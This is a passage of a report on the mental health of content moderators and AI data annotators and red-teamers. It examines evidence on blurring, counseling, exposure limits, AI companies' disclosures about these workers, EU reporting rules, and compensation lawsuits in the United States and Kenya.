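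Counting the prompts that models write would exaggerate how much human work automation saves. In the Constitutional AI experiment, models wrote about 630,000 hostile prompts. A crowdworker who held ten four-turn conversations an hour would write 40 prompts in that time, so people would have needed nearly 16,000 hours to write them all. But Anthropic would hardly have paid people to write that many, so most of those hours would never have been worked. A useful figure would compare how much harmful output testers read before and after automation.

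Testers' total exposure to harmful output could even have risen. The red-teamers whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed in 2023 expected more work, and one said their team was always overbooked because the company was releasing so many features. If automation halves the human hours per feature but the company releases three times as many features, testers spend 50 percent more time on harmful output in total. Gillespie and colleagues fear that automation will make the remaining red-teamers easier to overlook, and that companies will then spend less on looking after them.

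## Whether protective measures work for the people who remain

Employers try to protect moderators mainly by reducing how much harmful material they take in, for example by blurring images or limiting hours, and by helping them cope with what they have already seen, for example through counseling. In UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, a survey of 206 moderators, 81 percent said their employer needed to do more for their mental health, but the result doesn't show which measures would help. The best evidence is on viewing tools such as blurring, because researchers can test them on volunteers in under an hour, while a fair test of counseling or shorter hours would take months.

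### Blurring, grayscale and muted sound

Blurring hides details such as wounds, and grayscale removes the red of blood. Both should make an image less upsetting while leaving enough visible for a moderator to judge it. In 2019 Facebook gave its moderators settings to blur images and video and to mute sound.

Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, compared six ways of showing images to crowdworkers. Each person judged nine images: three sexual, three violent and three harmless. One group saw them unblurred, and two saw them with a fixed blur. The other three groups saw them with a strong blur that they could remove. One group used a slider, one clicked to uncover small areas permanently, and one hovered the mouse over an area to uncover it briefly.

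| Design | Accuracy compared with unblurred images | Said the work would leave them emotionally drained |
|---|---|---|
| Unblurred | – | 40% |
| Medium fixed blur | 11.5 points lower | 30% |
| Strong fixed blur | 26.9 points lower | 19% |
| Slider | 4.5 points lower (not significant) | 36% |
| Click | 1.6 points lower (not significant) | 51% |
| Hover | 0.4 points higher (not significant) | 18% |

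Hovering did best overall. Workers who used it were as accurate and about as fast as those who saw unblurred images, and they expected significantly less exhaustion. Clicking did worst on exhaustion, probably because workers had to click so many times to see enough of an image. The slider improved positive mood, but no interactive design reduced negative mood. To answer the exhaustion questions, workers had to imagine doing the task as a job after trying it for about 15 minutes. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether hovering prevents illness, though it does show that hovering doesn't hurt performance.

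Simpler versions of these tools have done worse. *No Evidence of Protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments as evidence against Meta's blurring and grayscale options. In both, people judged disturbing images in a simulated moderation job. The first experiment randomly assigned 309 people to see original, blurred or grayscale images. Anxiety and negative mood rose by about the same amount in all three groups. People who saw blurred images said they put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, which may be why blurring did not help.

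In the second experiment, 365 people chose their own format, and 70 percent chose the original images, mostly because they wanted to judge them accurately. Those who chose blurred or gray images fared no better, although many believed their choice had made the task easier to bear. However, people who expected to be upset may have been more likely to choose blurred or gray images, so only the first experiment is a fair test of the formats.

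The main evidence for grayscale comes from a 2019 study of Google moderators reviewing real content. According to Das and colleagues, grayscale improved the moderators' positive mood, while blurring irritated them. But the moderators knew what had changed and may have expected to feel better. Grayscale probably does little harm, but its benefit is small at best.

More selective filters may do better. In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), partly blurring an image reduced negative feelings by about 26 percent on average, and 96 percent of participants could still interpret it. They relied mainly on the parts left clear, so the method works only if the software leaves visible the parts people need to interpret the image. Participants rated their feelings while looking at an image, not the memories that came back later.

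Moderators also need to be able to use such tools without penalty. One former TikTok moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that a feature for graying out parts of images made violations easy to miss, which lowered accuracy scores. A moderator who has 50 seconds per item and loses a bonus for mistakes may not use an optional blur.

Muting should help most with screams and other distressing sounds. Reviewers cannot use it when the violation is in the speech, as with a spoken threat, unless the software supplies a transcript. The experiments above used still images, so they provide no evidence about sound.

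### Imagined glass and pleasant pictures

Guides for journalists who handle traumatic images sometimes suggest imagining a pane of bulletproof glass in front of the screen to make the images feel farther away. Because this costs nothing and needs no change to the software, McDonough and colleagues tested whether it could protect moderators.

Researchers recruited 202 people online and had each judge 32 images, half of which clearly broke the rules. A random half of the participants received the glass instruction, described how the glass would look at their own desk, and got three reminders during the task. Afterwards, everyone read an unrelated article for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind involuntarily.

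The glass group averaged 9.4 such intrusions and the other group 9.9, a difference well within what chance would produce. Anxiety, on a scale from 6 to 24, rose from about 9 to about 14 in both groups. The glass group rated its intrusions as less vivid (4.8 against 5.6 out of 7), less unwanted and less intrusive, but not significantly less distressing. McDonough and colleagues conclude that nobody should recommend the technique to moderators. That seems right, although the experiment lasted a single session and only 13 participants said they had worked as moderators.

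Anxiety rose by about 6 points among the 40 people in the glass group who thought the technique had helped them, and by less than 4 points among those who thought it had not. Perhaps the people most upset by the images were also the most eager to believe the technique had helped. The comparison was exploratory and the groups were small, but it is a reason not to judge a protective measure by how many users think it helps.

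Employers can also try to make breaks more restful. *Awe Versus Aww* (2022) describes an experiment in which people with moderation experience worked a simulated 45-minute day that included either an ordinary break or one with pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes. According to McDonough and colleagues, the pictures increased stress and distress. The experimenters suspected that the pictures had set off compassion fatigue, the exhaustion that comes from caring about others' suffering. *HateBuffer* cites another study in which pleasant videos during breaks reduced negative emotions among people labeling videos of car accidents. The effect may depend on the task, so employers would do well to test such breaks before making them standard.

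### Limits, rotation and the right to skip

A daily limit is the most direct protection because it reduces how much harmful content people see. Spence and DeMarco found higher distress with daily exposure, which supports limits indirectly but doesn't show how many hours or items are safe.

Spence and DeMarco recommend mandatory breaks and rotating people between harmful and milder content, and write that both have been shown to reduce distress. Their source is a 2019 work by Newton, apparently the journalist Casey Newton's reporting on Facebook moderators, which is not a controlled test.

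Rotation changes the timing of exposure, but not necessarily the amount. Suppose five moderators share a queue with 100 severe items a day. Without rotation, each sees 20 a day, or 100 in a five-day week. If they take turns, each sees all 100 on one day and none on the other four. The finding about daily exposure suggests that the four free days might help. But the moderators in that survey who saw distressing material weekly probably also saw less of it in total, so the survey can't show whether seeing 100 items in one day is better than seeing 20 every day.

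Rotation also requires milder work to rotate into. If AI takes over most of the mild posts, a moderator may have only appeals or audits to do on the other four days, or may lose those days' pay.

A right to skip lets moderators avoid the material that hurts them most. A moderator with a small child, for example, might skip child abuse but be able to handle animal cruelty. The skipped item usually goes to a colleague, so total exposure falls only if the platform lets software decide the item instead. Skipping also requires a warning, because otherwise moderators have to watch a video to find out what it contains. Abdelkadir and colleagues report that moderators in Africa generally have to decide every item, however graphic.

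### Support from colleagues and counselors

Colleagues know what the work is like and have signed the same confidentiality agreements, so moderators can talk to them more freely than to their families. Spence, Harrison and colleagues interviewed 11 moderators of child sexual abuse material for *Content moderators’ strategies for coping with the stress of moderating content online* and found that such social support was important.

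*Content moderator coping strategies* looks at the same question using Spence and colleagues' 2024 survey. More than 80 percent of respondents talked to colleagues about distressing material, and they were better off than those who didn't. Talking to people outside work was not linked to being better off. Colleagues may be better at helping, or distress may have kept some respondents from talking to them.

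The survey found no link between using the employer's wellbeing services and lower distress. This does not show that the services fail, because people who feel worse are more likely to seek help. Suppose moderators who go to counseling start with a distress score of 20, and those who don't go start at 15. If counseling lowers scores by five points, both groups will score 15 by the time of the survey, which will find no difference even though the counseling worked well. The survey also did not distinguish occasional from frequent users of the services.

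Moderators whose employer offered a support service were less distressed than those without one, whether or not they used it. Moderators who felt able to talk to their managers were also less distressed, but those who did talk to them were not. People may feel safer knowing that help is available. More likely, employers who provide counseling and approachable managers also treat their staff better in other ways.

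In the later survey by Spence and DeMarco, 61 percent of moderators said the service made them feel valued or heard, and 40 percent said it improved their mental health. Both percentages include the 50 of 160 respondents who never used the service, so the approval rate among users could be much higher. On a secondary trauma scale from 17 to 85, users scored 46.4 and nonusers scored 50.5. Users' general distress was not significantly lower than nonusers'.

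The service was popular, and it may have reduced trauma symptoms a little. Feeling valued matters in itself, but the glass experiment shows why it can't replace a measure of health. A company could find out more by offering a new counseling program to half of its moderators, chosen at random, and to the rest six months later. Until the second group started, any difference between the groups would reflect the program rather than who sought help.

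McDonough and colleagues report that moderators' burnout and secondary traumatic stress stayed about the same over a three-month resilience program, while their resilience fell slightly. Without a comparison group, such a result could mean that the program did nothing or that it kept people from getting worse.

### Why African moderators distrust company programs

All 15 moderators interviewed by Abdelkadir and colleagues found their employers' wellness programs unhelpful. Their most common complaint was that what they told counselors reached managers and coworkers. Some stopped talking about anything sensitive because they feared that managers would punish them.

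The moderators also doubted the counselors' training. One counselor asked a moderator to describe the worst part of an image, which made the moderator picture it again. Confronting a memory can be part of trauma therapy, but a counselor who prompts it without proper training or enough time may add to the distress. Another counselor had never heard of the fear of dotted patterns that one moderator had developed. Some counselors did understand the problems and passed recommendations to management, which ignored them.

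One moderator calculated that two therapists could see at most 42 people a day, when more than 200 were on shift. Each person could have about one 20-minute session a week if every slot were used. That is little support for people with severe symptoms, but hiring more therapists would not help much if moderators don't trust them.

Group activities worked no better. One employer scheduled team-building on weekends and threatened to deduct the cost from the pay of anyone who didn't attend. Moderators who left the job and returned home to other countries got a hotline number in Kenya, which one South African could not afford to call.

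These accounts are compatible with the 61 percent in Spence and DeMarco's survey, because the company in that survey had tailored its service to moderators. Even so, about 31 percent of respondents had at least some concern about confidentiality, and their average distress score was 16.9, compared with 11.8 for the others. Distress can make people suspicious, so leaks need not explain the whole gap. Still, independent counselors who report nothing to the employer would be an obvious improvement, and several African moderators asked for them.

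### Screening before hiring

Employers could also try to hire people whom the work is less likely to harm. Moderators told Abdelkadir and colleagues that recruiters had not asked about their mental health, so people with earlier traumas took the job without knowing what it involved. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, 16 of the 46 moderators who saw distressing material daily still had healthy or low distress scores. Some people evidently cope well, at least for a while, but nobody had predicted who they would be.

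A test meant to screen out vulnerable applicants could also exclude many who would be fine. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants would become seriously distressed in the job, and the test flags 14 of them along with 24 of the other 80. If the employer hires everyone who isn't flagged, six of the 62 people hired become distressed, or about 10 percent instead of 20. This would be a real gain, but 24 people would lose a job they could have done safely. Applicants who need the money would also have a reason to hide past trauma. An honest job description would let people with such a history decide for themselves, and it would be easier to introduce.

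### Text work and red-teaming

Blurring a paragraph makes it unreadable, so moderators who review text need a different tool. The system tested in *HateBuffer* covers the name of the group under attack and replaces insults with milder wording. In the full version, moderators can click to see the original.

The researchers divided 80 people into four groups, which judged 100 comments each with different combinations of these features. The groups ended with similar levels of fatigue and negative emotion. Accuracy stayed between 0.75 and 0.80, and the groups that saw milder wording caught slightly more hate speech. In interviews, users still described the tool as a buffer that gave them time to prepare for the worst. With only about 20 people per group and one short task, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

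Annotators who compare chatbot responses could use a similar tool when they only need to know whether a response gives dangerous instructions. It would work less well for judging tone, which the software would have changed. Red-teamers can't avoid seeing the prompts they write, but a grader model could summarize the output and let them open only what they need.

Time limits, rotation, peer support and counseling don't depend on the format of the material, so employers can offer them for text work and red-teaming too. Red-teamers particularly need the right to refuse a topic, because they have to imagine the abuse as well as read about it. They may also need counselors who understand guilt about helping to produce harmful material, since a program designed around disturbing images might overlook that guilt.

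### What a vendor can do without its client

Vendors can afford some of these measures on their own, but others reduce how many items a vendor can process, so they require the client to relax its quotas or pay more.

| Measure | Main effect | What it requires from the client |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring, grayscale, muting | Weakens exposure | Software that allows it, and tolerance for any lost accuracy |
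| Daily limits | Lower exposure per person | Lower quotas, or money for more staff |
| Rotation | Spreads exposure | A supply of milder work |
| Right to skip | Moves exposure to others, or to software | No penalty for skipped items |
| Peer support | Helps people cope | Paid time away from the queue |
| Counseling | Treats the effects | Little, if sessions are short |
| Screening | Changes who is exposed | Nothing, though hiring may take longer |

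A weekly 20-minute counseling session takes less than 1 percent of a 40-hour week. Cutting a moderator's time on severe material from eight hours a day to four means hiring a second person to cover the rest, unless the client accepts slower reviews. A vendor competing on price therefore has a strong reason to choose counseling, even though limiting exposure would prevent some of the harm that counseling is supposed to treat.

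Clients can unintentionally encourage vendors to put output ahead of moderators' wellness. A current TikTok moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that the platform's representatives always stressed wellness during training, but that on the vendor's floor it was "just working, working, working." To get its advice followed, a client could write breaks and exposure limits into the contract and lower the quotas to allow for them.

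## What AI companies disclose about this workforce

In a 2022 paper on OpenAI's classifier for harmful text, Markov and colleagues at the company gave an unusually specific account of how it protected its annotators. They write that annotators were "vetted by counselors" and learned about "the risks and potential harms of working with sensitive data" before they agreed to take part. Vendors gave them "access to mental health and wellness resources", and they had "the right to opt out at any point".

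Workers on Sama's project for OpenAI later disputed two of these claims. The Kenyans who petitioned parliament said nobody had adequately warned them, and those who spoke to Time said counseling was rare and unhelpful. OpenAI told Time it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty. This is weaker than the paper's wording and suggests that OpenAI was relying on what Sama had told it. It is unclear from the complaints whether a counselor vetted the workers beforehand.

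The statement also may not cover Sama's labelers. Markov and colleagues credit "our data vendors" but name none in the main text. Sama labeled harmful text for an OpenAI classifier until early 2022, and OpenAI released the paper later that year, so some of the labels may well have come from Sama's workers in Nairobi. But the statement is in the present tense, and OpenAI may have made better arrangements with other vendors by the time the paper came out. If the paper had named the vendors, journalists could have checked the statement with their workers.

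Most of what AI companies publish about annotators is policy, such as a statement that annotators can opt out without losing pay. Reporting how many opted out, for example 12 of 200 last year, would be more informative. It would be better still if an independent auditor with access to the records and the workers confirmed that the policy held for those 12.

### What the Transparency Index asks

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of these companies. It scores 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, on 100 yes-or-no questions about what each discloses. Three of the questions concern the people who produce training data: where the company gets new human-made data, what instructions the workers receive, and how the company treats them.

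To earn the point for treatment of workers, a company must state their pay in dollars or local currency, name any country where at least a quarter of them are located, and describe their labor protections. The point is for disclosure, so a company can earn it however bad the conditions are. The researchers' sample answer describes an imaginary vendor that pays workers in Kenya 15,000 shillings a month, well below the 21,000 that Sama's junior labelers earned in basic pay. A company can even earn the point by stating that it does not know how the workers are treated.

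Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on all three questions. Microsoft declined to take part.

IBM and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, did better. IBM earned every point for disclosing what went into its model, including the three on human-made data. AI21 Labs missed only one of the 12 points on how it acquired data, apparently the one for naming licensed sources, so it probably earned those three too. Both companies sell text models to businesses, so they may need fewer people to read harmful material than a company with a popular chatbot, and therefore have less to disclose. In the 2024 edition, some of the new information about labor came from companies that said they used no human labor to create training data.

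The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but this exaggerates the decline in openness because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 questions and made some of the others stricter. Falling participation is clearer evidence of that decline. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, which runs the project, 74 percent of the companies it contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30 percent in 2025.

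The next table shows what the five companies told the researchers or had published by late 2025. Newer models have since replaced all the ones listed.

| Company and model | Who labels or tests | Vendors | Countries | Pay | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | In-house teams, vendors and paid contractors | Withheld as "proprietary" | Not given | "Fair and ethical", no amount | Wellbeing standards in vendor contracts |
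| Google, Gemini 2.5 | People who supply preferences and revise responses | Withheld for "safety and security reasons" | Not given | Above "the local living wage", no amount | General guidance on instructions and communication |
| OpenAI, o3 | "Human trainers and researchers" | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
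| xAI, Grok 3 | No information | No information | No information | No information | No information |

In their answers on labor practices, none of the five companies says how much harmful material workers see, or how a mistreated worker could complain or claim compensation.

### Anthropic's contract terms

Anthropic discloses the most about worker protection. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the system card for Claude 4, in which Anthropic promises to use only platforms "aligned with our belief in providing fair and ethical compensation to workers". This promise is hard to test because it sets no minimum wage, and a platform could share the belief while paying very little. In the card, Anthropic also requires a commitment to "safe workplace practices regardless of location". More than a year later, Anthropic still described the workers' tasks in the same words in the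 card for Claude Fable 5.1.

Anthropic's standard agreement with its suppliers has more force. A vendor of crowd work must "comply with the minimum expectations and consider implementing best practices" in Anthropic's wellbeing standards. The minimum expectations are binding, but a vendor can consider the best practices, decide against them, and still comply with the agreement. How well the agreement protects workers therefore depends largely on which protections Anthropic made minimum expectations. The agreement links to a copy of the standards, so outsiders can at least check what vendors have promised.

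Stanford CRFM acknowledged that Anthropic provides "significant information" about labor protections, but gave it no point because it disclosed nothing about pay. Anthropic and xAI therefore both score zero on this item, although Anthropic published standards for its vendors and xAI published nothing.

Workers may get little from these standards if their employer ignores them. The agreement is between Anthropic and the vendor, and ConductAtlas' *Crowd Worker Welfare and Procurement Standards*, an AI-written summary of the later Claude Opus 4.8 card, describes the same arrangement. A worker whose vendor refuses breaks is not a party to the agreement and probably could not enforce it. On some platforms, workers may not know which AI company they are working for. To find violations, Anthropic would have to inspect its vendors or give workers a way to report problems. The passages that Stanford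 CRFM quotes from the card and the agreement don't mention either.

Anthropic treats the names of its data vendors as a trade secret, but a name can sometimes be found in privacy disclosures, where companies list their subprocessors, outside firms that may handle customers' data. Anthropic's list includes Nutun for trust and safety work, according to ConductAtlas' *Nutun as Trust and Safety Subprocessor*, an AI-written summary marked as low-confidence. The listing doesn't show how many staff Nutun has or whether they read harmful conversations.

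Companies can also disclose what they pay these workers. Anthropic published what it paid its red-teamers in 2022, with no apparent harm to the company.

### Google and the Partnership on AI guidance

Google and OpenAI both refer to *Responsible Sourcing of Data Enrichment Services* (2021), a white paper from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups. "Data enrichment" means labeling and similar work. Citing the white paper, Markov and colleagues commit OpenAI only to striving "to follow current best practices".

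Google describes what it did in more detail. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* includes Google's list of five steps, which it developed with the Partnership:

- Choose a suitable way to pay workers, and pay all of them more than the local living wage.
- Run a pilot before launching a project.
- Find workers who suit the task.
- Give them verified instructions or training materials.
- Keep up clear, regular communication with them.

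Google says it tried the resulting policies on a few data collection projects and later extended them to the wider organization. This is the best evidence that a large AI company has put the guidance into practice, but it comes from Google itself. Google did not publish how many projects follow the steps, what their workers earn or whether anyone checks that the steps are followed. Stanford CRFM withheld the point because Google's answer describes its general approach rather than how people who worked on Gemini 2.5 were treated.

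The promise of a living wage is the easiest of the five to test, but the result depends on how the living wage is calculated, as it did for Sama. Testing it would require Google to publish its minimum pay for each country and how it sets that minimum.

None of the five steps deals specifically with disturbing material. Google covers that in a separate document for suppliers, *Wellness Standards for Sensitive Content Moderation*. Google expects suppliers to provide "safe and healthy working conditions" for people who review graphic, violent, sexual or egregious content, and calls its standards "minimum expectations only". The document applies to moderation "for/on Google products and services", which clearly includes reviewing YouTube videos. It is less clear whether it covers an annotator who compares Gemini's responses to a request for a poison recipe, although the risk to that person may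 be similar.

Google withheld its sources of human-made data, arguing that details about training data could help attackers reconstruct or manipulate it. This is a reasonable concern about datasets, and perhaps about vendors' names, since an attacker might try to bribe a vendor's annotators. It is much less convincing for pay rates, because knowing what annotators earn an hour would not help anyone tamper with Gemini.

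Google was more open about AI-generated data and earned both points for it. It uses existing models to write hostile prompts, "in addition to human interactions". To correct bad responses, it combines methods "loosely inspired by Constitutional AI" with "human intervention". Google thus confirms that both models and people do this work, but it does not publish the share done by each, which is needed to judge how much work people have been spared.

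### OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

OpenAI has become less open about its annotators since 2022. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the company's reply to all three questions about human-made data is "Not disclosed". The system card for o3 mentions information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate", and OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists "human-generated text" among its sources. Neither phrase shows whether any of these people handled harmful material. In 2022, OpenAI said it vetted and counseled its annotators. It may still do so, but it did not repeat those claims for o3 when the Stanford researchers asked about labor protections.

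Meta also replied "Not disclosed" to all three questions, according to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*. It earned the point for listing every method it used to acquire data. The list has public and licensed data and information from Meta's own products, but no human annotators. In a later answer about computing, Meta mentioned that "annotation" took place on its own infrastructure, though software may have done it. But *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Meta hires outside contractors to read real conversations with its chatbot to improve its models. If contractors did this for Llama 4, the list was incomplete and Meta should not have earned the point.

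The contractors described seeing phone numbers, email addresses and, in two cases, selfies. Some of the conversations presumably also contained threats, sexual messages or talk of suicide. The contractors revealed what they had seen because they were concerned about users' privacy, and the article is mainly about the risk to users rather than to the people reading their conversations.

xAI provided nothing, and the researchers found no public information on how it acquired data, according to Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*. The closest document was a privacy policy about users' conversations. Journalists had to rely on current and former workers to learn that xAI employs hundreds of tutors and warns them about disturbing content.

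xAI has also gone to court against a disclosure law. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. Sokhansanj considers the law modest. It concerns the data rather than the pay or health of the people who produced it, so even full compliance would leave most of the table above empty.

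Among the companies that declined to take part in the Index, one said it was too busy to prepare a report, and another said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses. Wan and colleagues do not say which company gave which reason, so Microsoft's reason is unknown.

Microsoft has, however, supported research on the problem. *Locating Risk* (2025), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, concerns the people who design tasks for crowdworkers and decide whether to warn them about harmful content. It describes these warnings as "ad hoc, under-theorized, and structurally unsupported", meaning they depend largely on the individual designer. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) adds that employees who work with harmful content may get training and mental health support, while crowdworkers often work alone without either. Both papers provide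 useful evidence about the field, but not about what Microsoft's own annotators see or earn.

Most of the numbers now available come from outside the companies. Silva counted Google's and Microsoft's vendors from public information, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed American data workers about their pay. None of these researchers had access to company records. A company that considers such figures unfair could correct them by publishing its own.

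### What EU law requires platforms to report

Social media companies have to be more specific. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report how many people they assign to content moderation, broken down by official EU language. They must also describe those people's qualifications and the training and support they receive. Because these reports are mandatory, Microsoft has to report on moderation at LinkedIn even though it declined to take part in the Index.

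TikTok's total of 3,738 moderators for the EU comes from this kind of reporting. Outsiders can learn things from such numbers that they couldn't learn from a company's announcements or its promises to treat moderators well. For example, TikTok's totals fell by far more than the job cuts it had announced.

The breakdown by language matters for moderators as well as users. If TikTok divided its moderators evenly among the EU's 24 official languages, each would have about 156, but the German and French teams are presumably much larger than the Estonian or Maltese ones. If only six people cover a small language, a war or mass shooting could fill their queue with graphic videos. They cannot easily pass the work to colleagues who don't speak the language, so each may see far more of these videos than a German-speaking moderator does.

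A moderator who works in two languages may be counted under both, so the language figures can add up to more than the total. A count of German speakers does not show whether they work in Berlin or for a vendor in a cheaper country. Platforms also don't have to report how many severe items each person reviews, so that number could halve or double without changing the staffing figures.

Very large platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year of whether they have met their duties under the Act, including the duty to publish these reports. The staffing figures therefore get some of the outside checking that AI companies' statements lack. But an auditor can confirm that a platform described its counseling program without finding out whether moderators trust the counselors. Fairwork's assessment of Sama came closer to an independent check on working conditions, though it covered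 a vendor rather than the AI companies that hired it.

The language rule does not apply to AI training, because annotators who rank chatbot responses and red-teamers are not moderating a platform. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* covers that calendar year and follows Articles 15 and 24 of the Act. These articles also apply to many smaller services and do not require staffing figures by language. Article 15 does require companies to report the training and assistance they give moderators, so OpenAI must describe some support for people who review users' content. It has no similar duty to describe support for the people who label its training data.

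Meta publishes its integrity reports every six months to match the schedule of the reports it must publish under the Act. It has no comparable schedule for publishing information about the contractors who train its AI models, and little apparent reason to adopt one voluntarily while its competitors publish nothing.

### Figures that would test the claim

To find out whether AI feedback spares workers, an outsider would need figures from before and after a company adopted it. Those figures would have to cover vendors' workers as well as employees, and testing as well as training. Otherwise, a company could report a large fall in labeling when the same people had moved to red-teaming.

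| Figure needed | What it would show | Does any of the six companies publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items that people read for each model | Whether total exposure fell | Not for current models; Anthropic and OpenAI gave some label counts for experiments |
| The share of those items that were severe | Whether AI took over the worst material or only the mildest | Not for current models; OpenAI did for one sample (Markov and colleagues) |
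| The number of people exposed, and items per person each week | Whether exposure became concentrated on fewer people | Apparently not |
| Employer and country of those people | Whether the work moved to cheaper vendors | Apparently not |
| Regular health surveys of current and former workers | Whether fewer people became ill | Apparently not |

The number of people exposed matters because average exposure per person can hide turnover. If a vendor replaces its annotators every three months, each person sees a quarter of what someone who stayed all year would see. That lowers the average but exposes four times as many people.

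Health survey data would be the hardest to collect, since annotators are scattered across many vendors and often leave quickly, but companies already have some of the other figures. OpenAI paid Sama by the hour, so it must have known roughly how many hours of labeling it bought. It could publish the number of hours of safety labeling, testing and red-teaming it paid for in 2022 and in 2026, without naming a vendor or revealing anything about its datasets. A sharp fall in those hours while OpenAI released more models would be good evidence that people now read a smaller amount of harmful text. If the hours had risen, anyone making that claim would have to defend it differently, perhaps by arguing that the work would have grown even more without AI.

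## Who pays for injury and job loss

A moderator who develops PTSD needs treatment, may be unable to work for a while, and may still be ill long after the job ends. If the vendor then loses its contract, the moderator also loses their wages. Platforms and vendors have paid some of these costs, but workers, their families and public health services seem to have borne most of them.

### What the costs come to

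Moderators in Nairobi had medical cover of about 50,000 shillings (roughly $390), or 75,000 for some, according to court papers described in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026). If a therapist charges 4,000 shillings a session, the smaller amount pays for 12 sessions and leaves almost nothing for medication. Someone with severe PTSD would probably need more treatment than that.

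The best evidence on lost earnings is a randomized trial of 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, reports that those who got both the training and a referral to a job at Sama earned 37 percent more a month than the comparison group. Those who got only the training earned no more and were no more likely to have work. The gain evidently came from access to the job, so retraining may not make up for losing it. People who had worked at Sama and left were still earning more at the end of the study, but they had left one at a time, whereas in April 2026 Sama announced over 1,000 redundancies at once after Meta ended a contract.

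Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama issued those notices under section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act. The section requires a month's notice and at least 15 days' pay for each completed year of service. Vota gives the average stay at Sama's delivery center as 25 months, so a typical worker would be owed about one month's pay in severance, or about $238 at Sama's lowest 2025 salary. TikTok's Dublin staff were to get twice as many days' pay for each year of service, on far higher salaries. Workers whose fixed-term contracts expire may get no severance, because an expired contract is not normally a redundancy.

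### How outsourcing separates control from responsibility

A duty of care is a legal duty to take reasonable steps to avoid harming someone. Employers owe one to their employees almost everywhere. A company usually owes much less to its suppliers' employees, on the theory that the supplier runs its own workplace.

That theory fits moderation poorly. The platform writes the rules, supplies the software and decides which posts reach people. The vendor hires the moderators, sets their shifts and chooses the counselors. If a moderator becomes ill after years of watching footage of killings to meet a tight quota, each company can blame something the other controlled.

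More than two companies may be involved. In Kenya, Sama told a court that Meta had hired another contractor, which had then subcontracted the work to Sama. The judge remarked that this contractor remained anonymous, according to a later appeal judgment, *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (Kenya Law, 2024).

Courts that look past the contract usually ask who controlled the work. A platform that writes breaks and exposure limits into its vendors' contracts protects moderators, but it also creates evidence that it controls their work. This gives clients a legal incentive to leave everything to the vendor. A law that made clients liable whether or not they exercised control would remove that incentive.

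The cost would probably be small for a client. If 200 of 1,000 workers became ill in a year, and each needed $2,000 of treatment and lost $3,000 in pay, the total would be $1 million. That is 50 cents for each hour worked, if all 1,000 workers work 2,000 hours a year. Fifty cents is 4 percent of the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama, but about a third of what a junior labeler took home per hour. The client could absorb the cost much more easily than the workers could. A vendor that added it to its price might lose the contract to one that didn't.

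### Facebook's $52 million settlement

The largest payment to moderators so far came from a lawsuit in California. Selena Scola, who developed PTSD after moderating Facebook posts as a vendor's employee, sued Facebook in 2018. Her lawyers argued that Facebook, though not her employer, had kept enough control over the work to be responsible for making it safe. Facebook settled for $52 million in 2020 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on that argument.

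The settlement covered about 11,250 current and former moderators in four states. Each was due at least $1,000. A diagnosis such as PTSD added $1,500, several diagnoses could bring up to $6,000, and people who could document other losses could claim up to $50,000.

An equal split of the $52 million settlement would have given each moderator about $4,600 before lawyers' fees. Lawyers in the case cited rates of vicarious trauma as high as 50 percent, according to MDedge's *Facebook $52M settlement flags need to screen for vicarious trauma*. If half the moderators had a diagnosis, they would have shared about $41 million after everyone received the basic $1,000, or roughly $7,200 each, again before fees. That would cover less than a year of weekly therapy at $150 a session and leave nothing for lost earnings. A typical moderator without a diagnosis probably got little more than $1,000.

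Facebook also agreed to improve counseling for current moderators and to let them mute videos by default. Moderators outside the United States, including those in Nairobi, got no money from the settlement. YouTube later settled a similar American case for $4.3 million.

### The Kenyan cases

Daniel Motaung, a South African, moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi and led an attempt to unionize there in 2019. Sama dismissed him. According to Vota, Sama accused him in the dismissal letter of putting its relationship with Facebook at great risk, but Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. In May 2022 he sued both companies, alleging human trafficking, union busting and inadequate mental health support.

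A much larger group sued in March 2023, after Sama announced it would stop moderating for Facebook. They argued that the layoffs were retaliation for Motaung's lawsuit. They also said that Majorel, the vendor that took over the work, had refused to hire them. Their lawyers alleged that Meta had told Majorel to avoid Sama's former moderators, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*, a timeline of the case. Sama replied that it was abolishing every moderation job, so it did not have to choose whom to dismiss.

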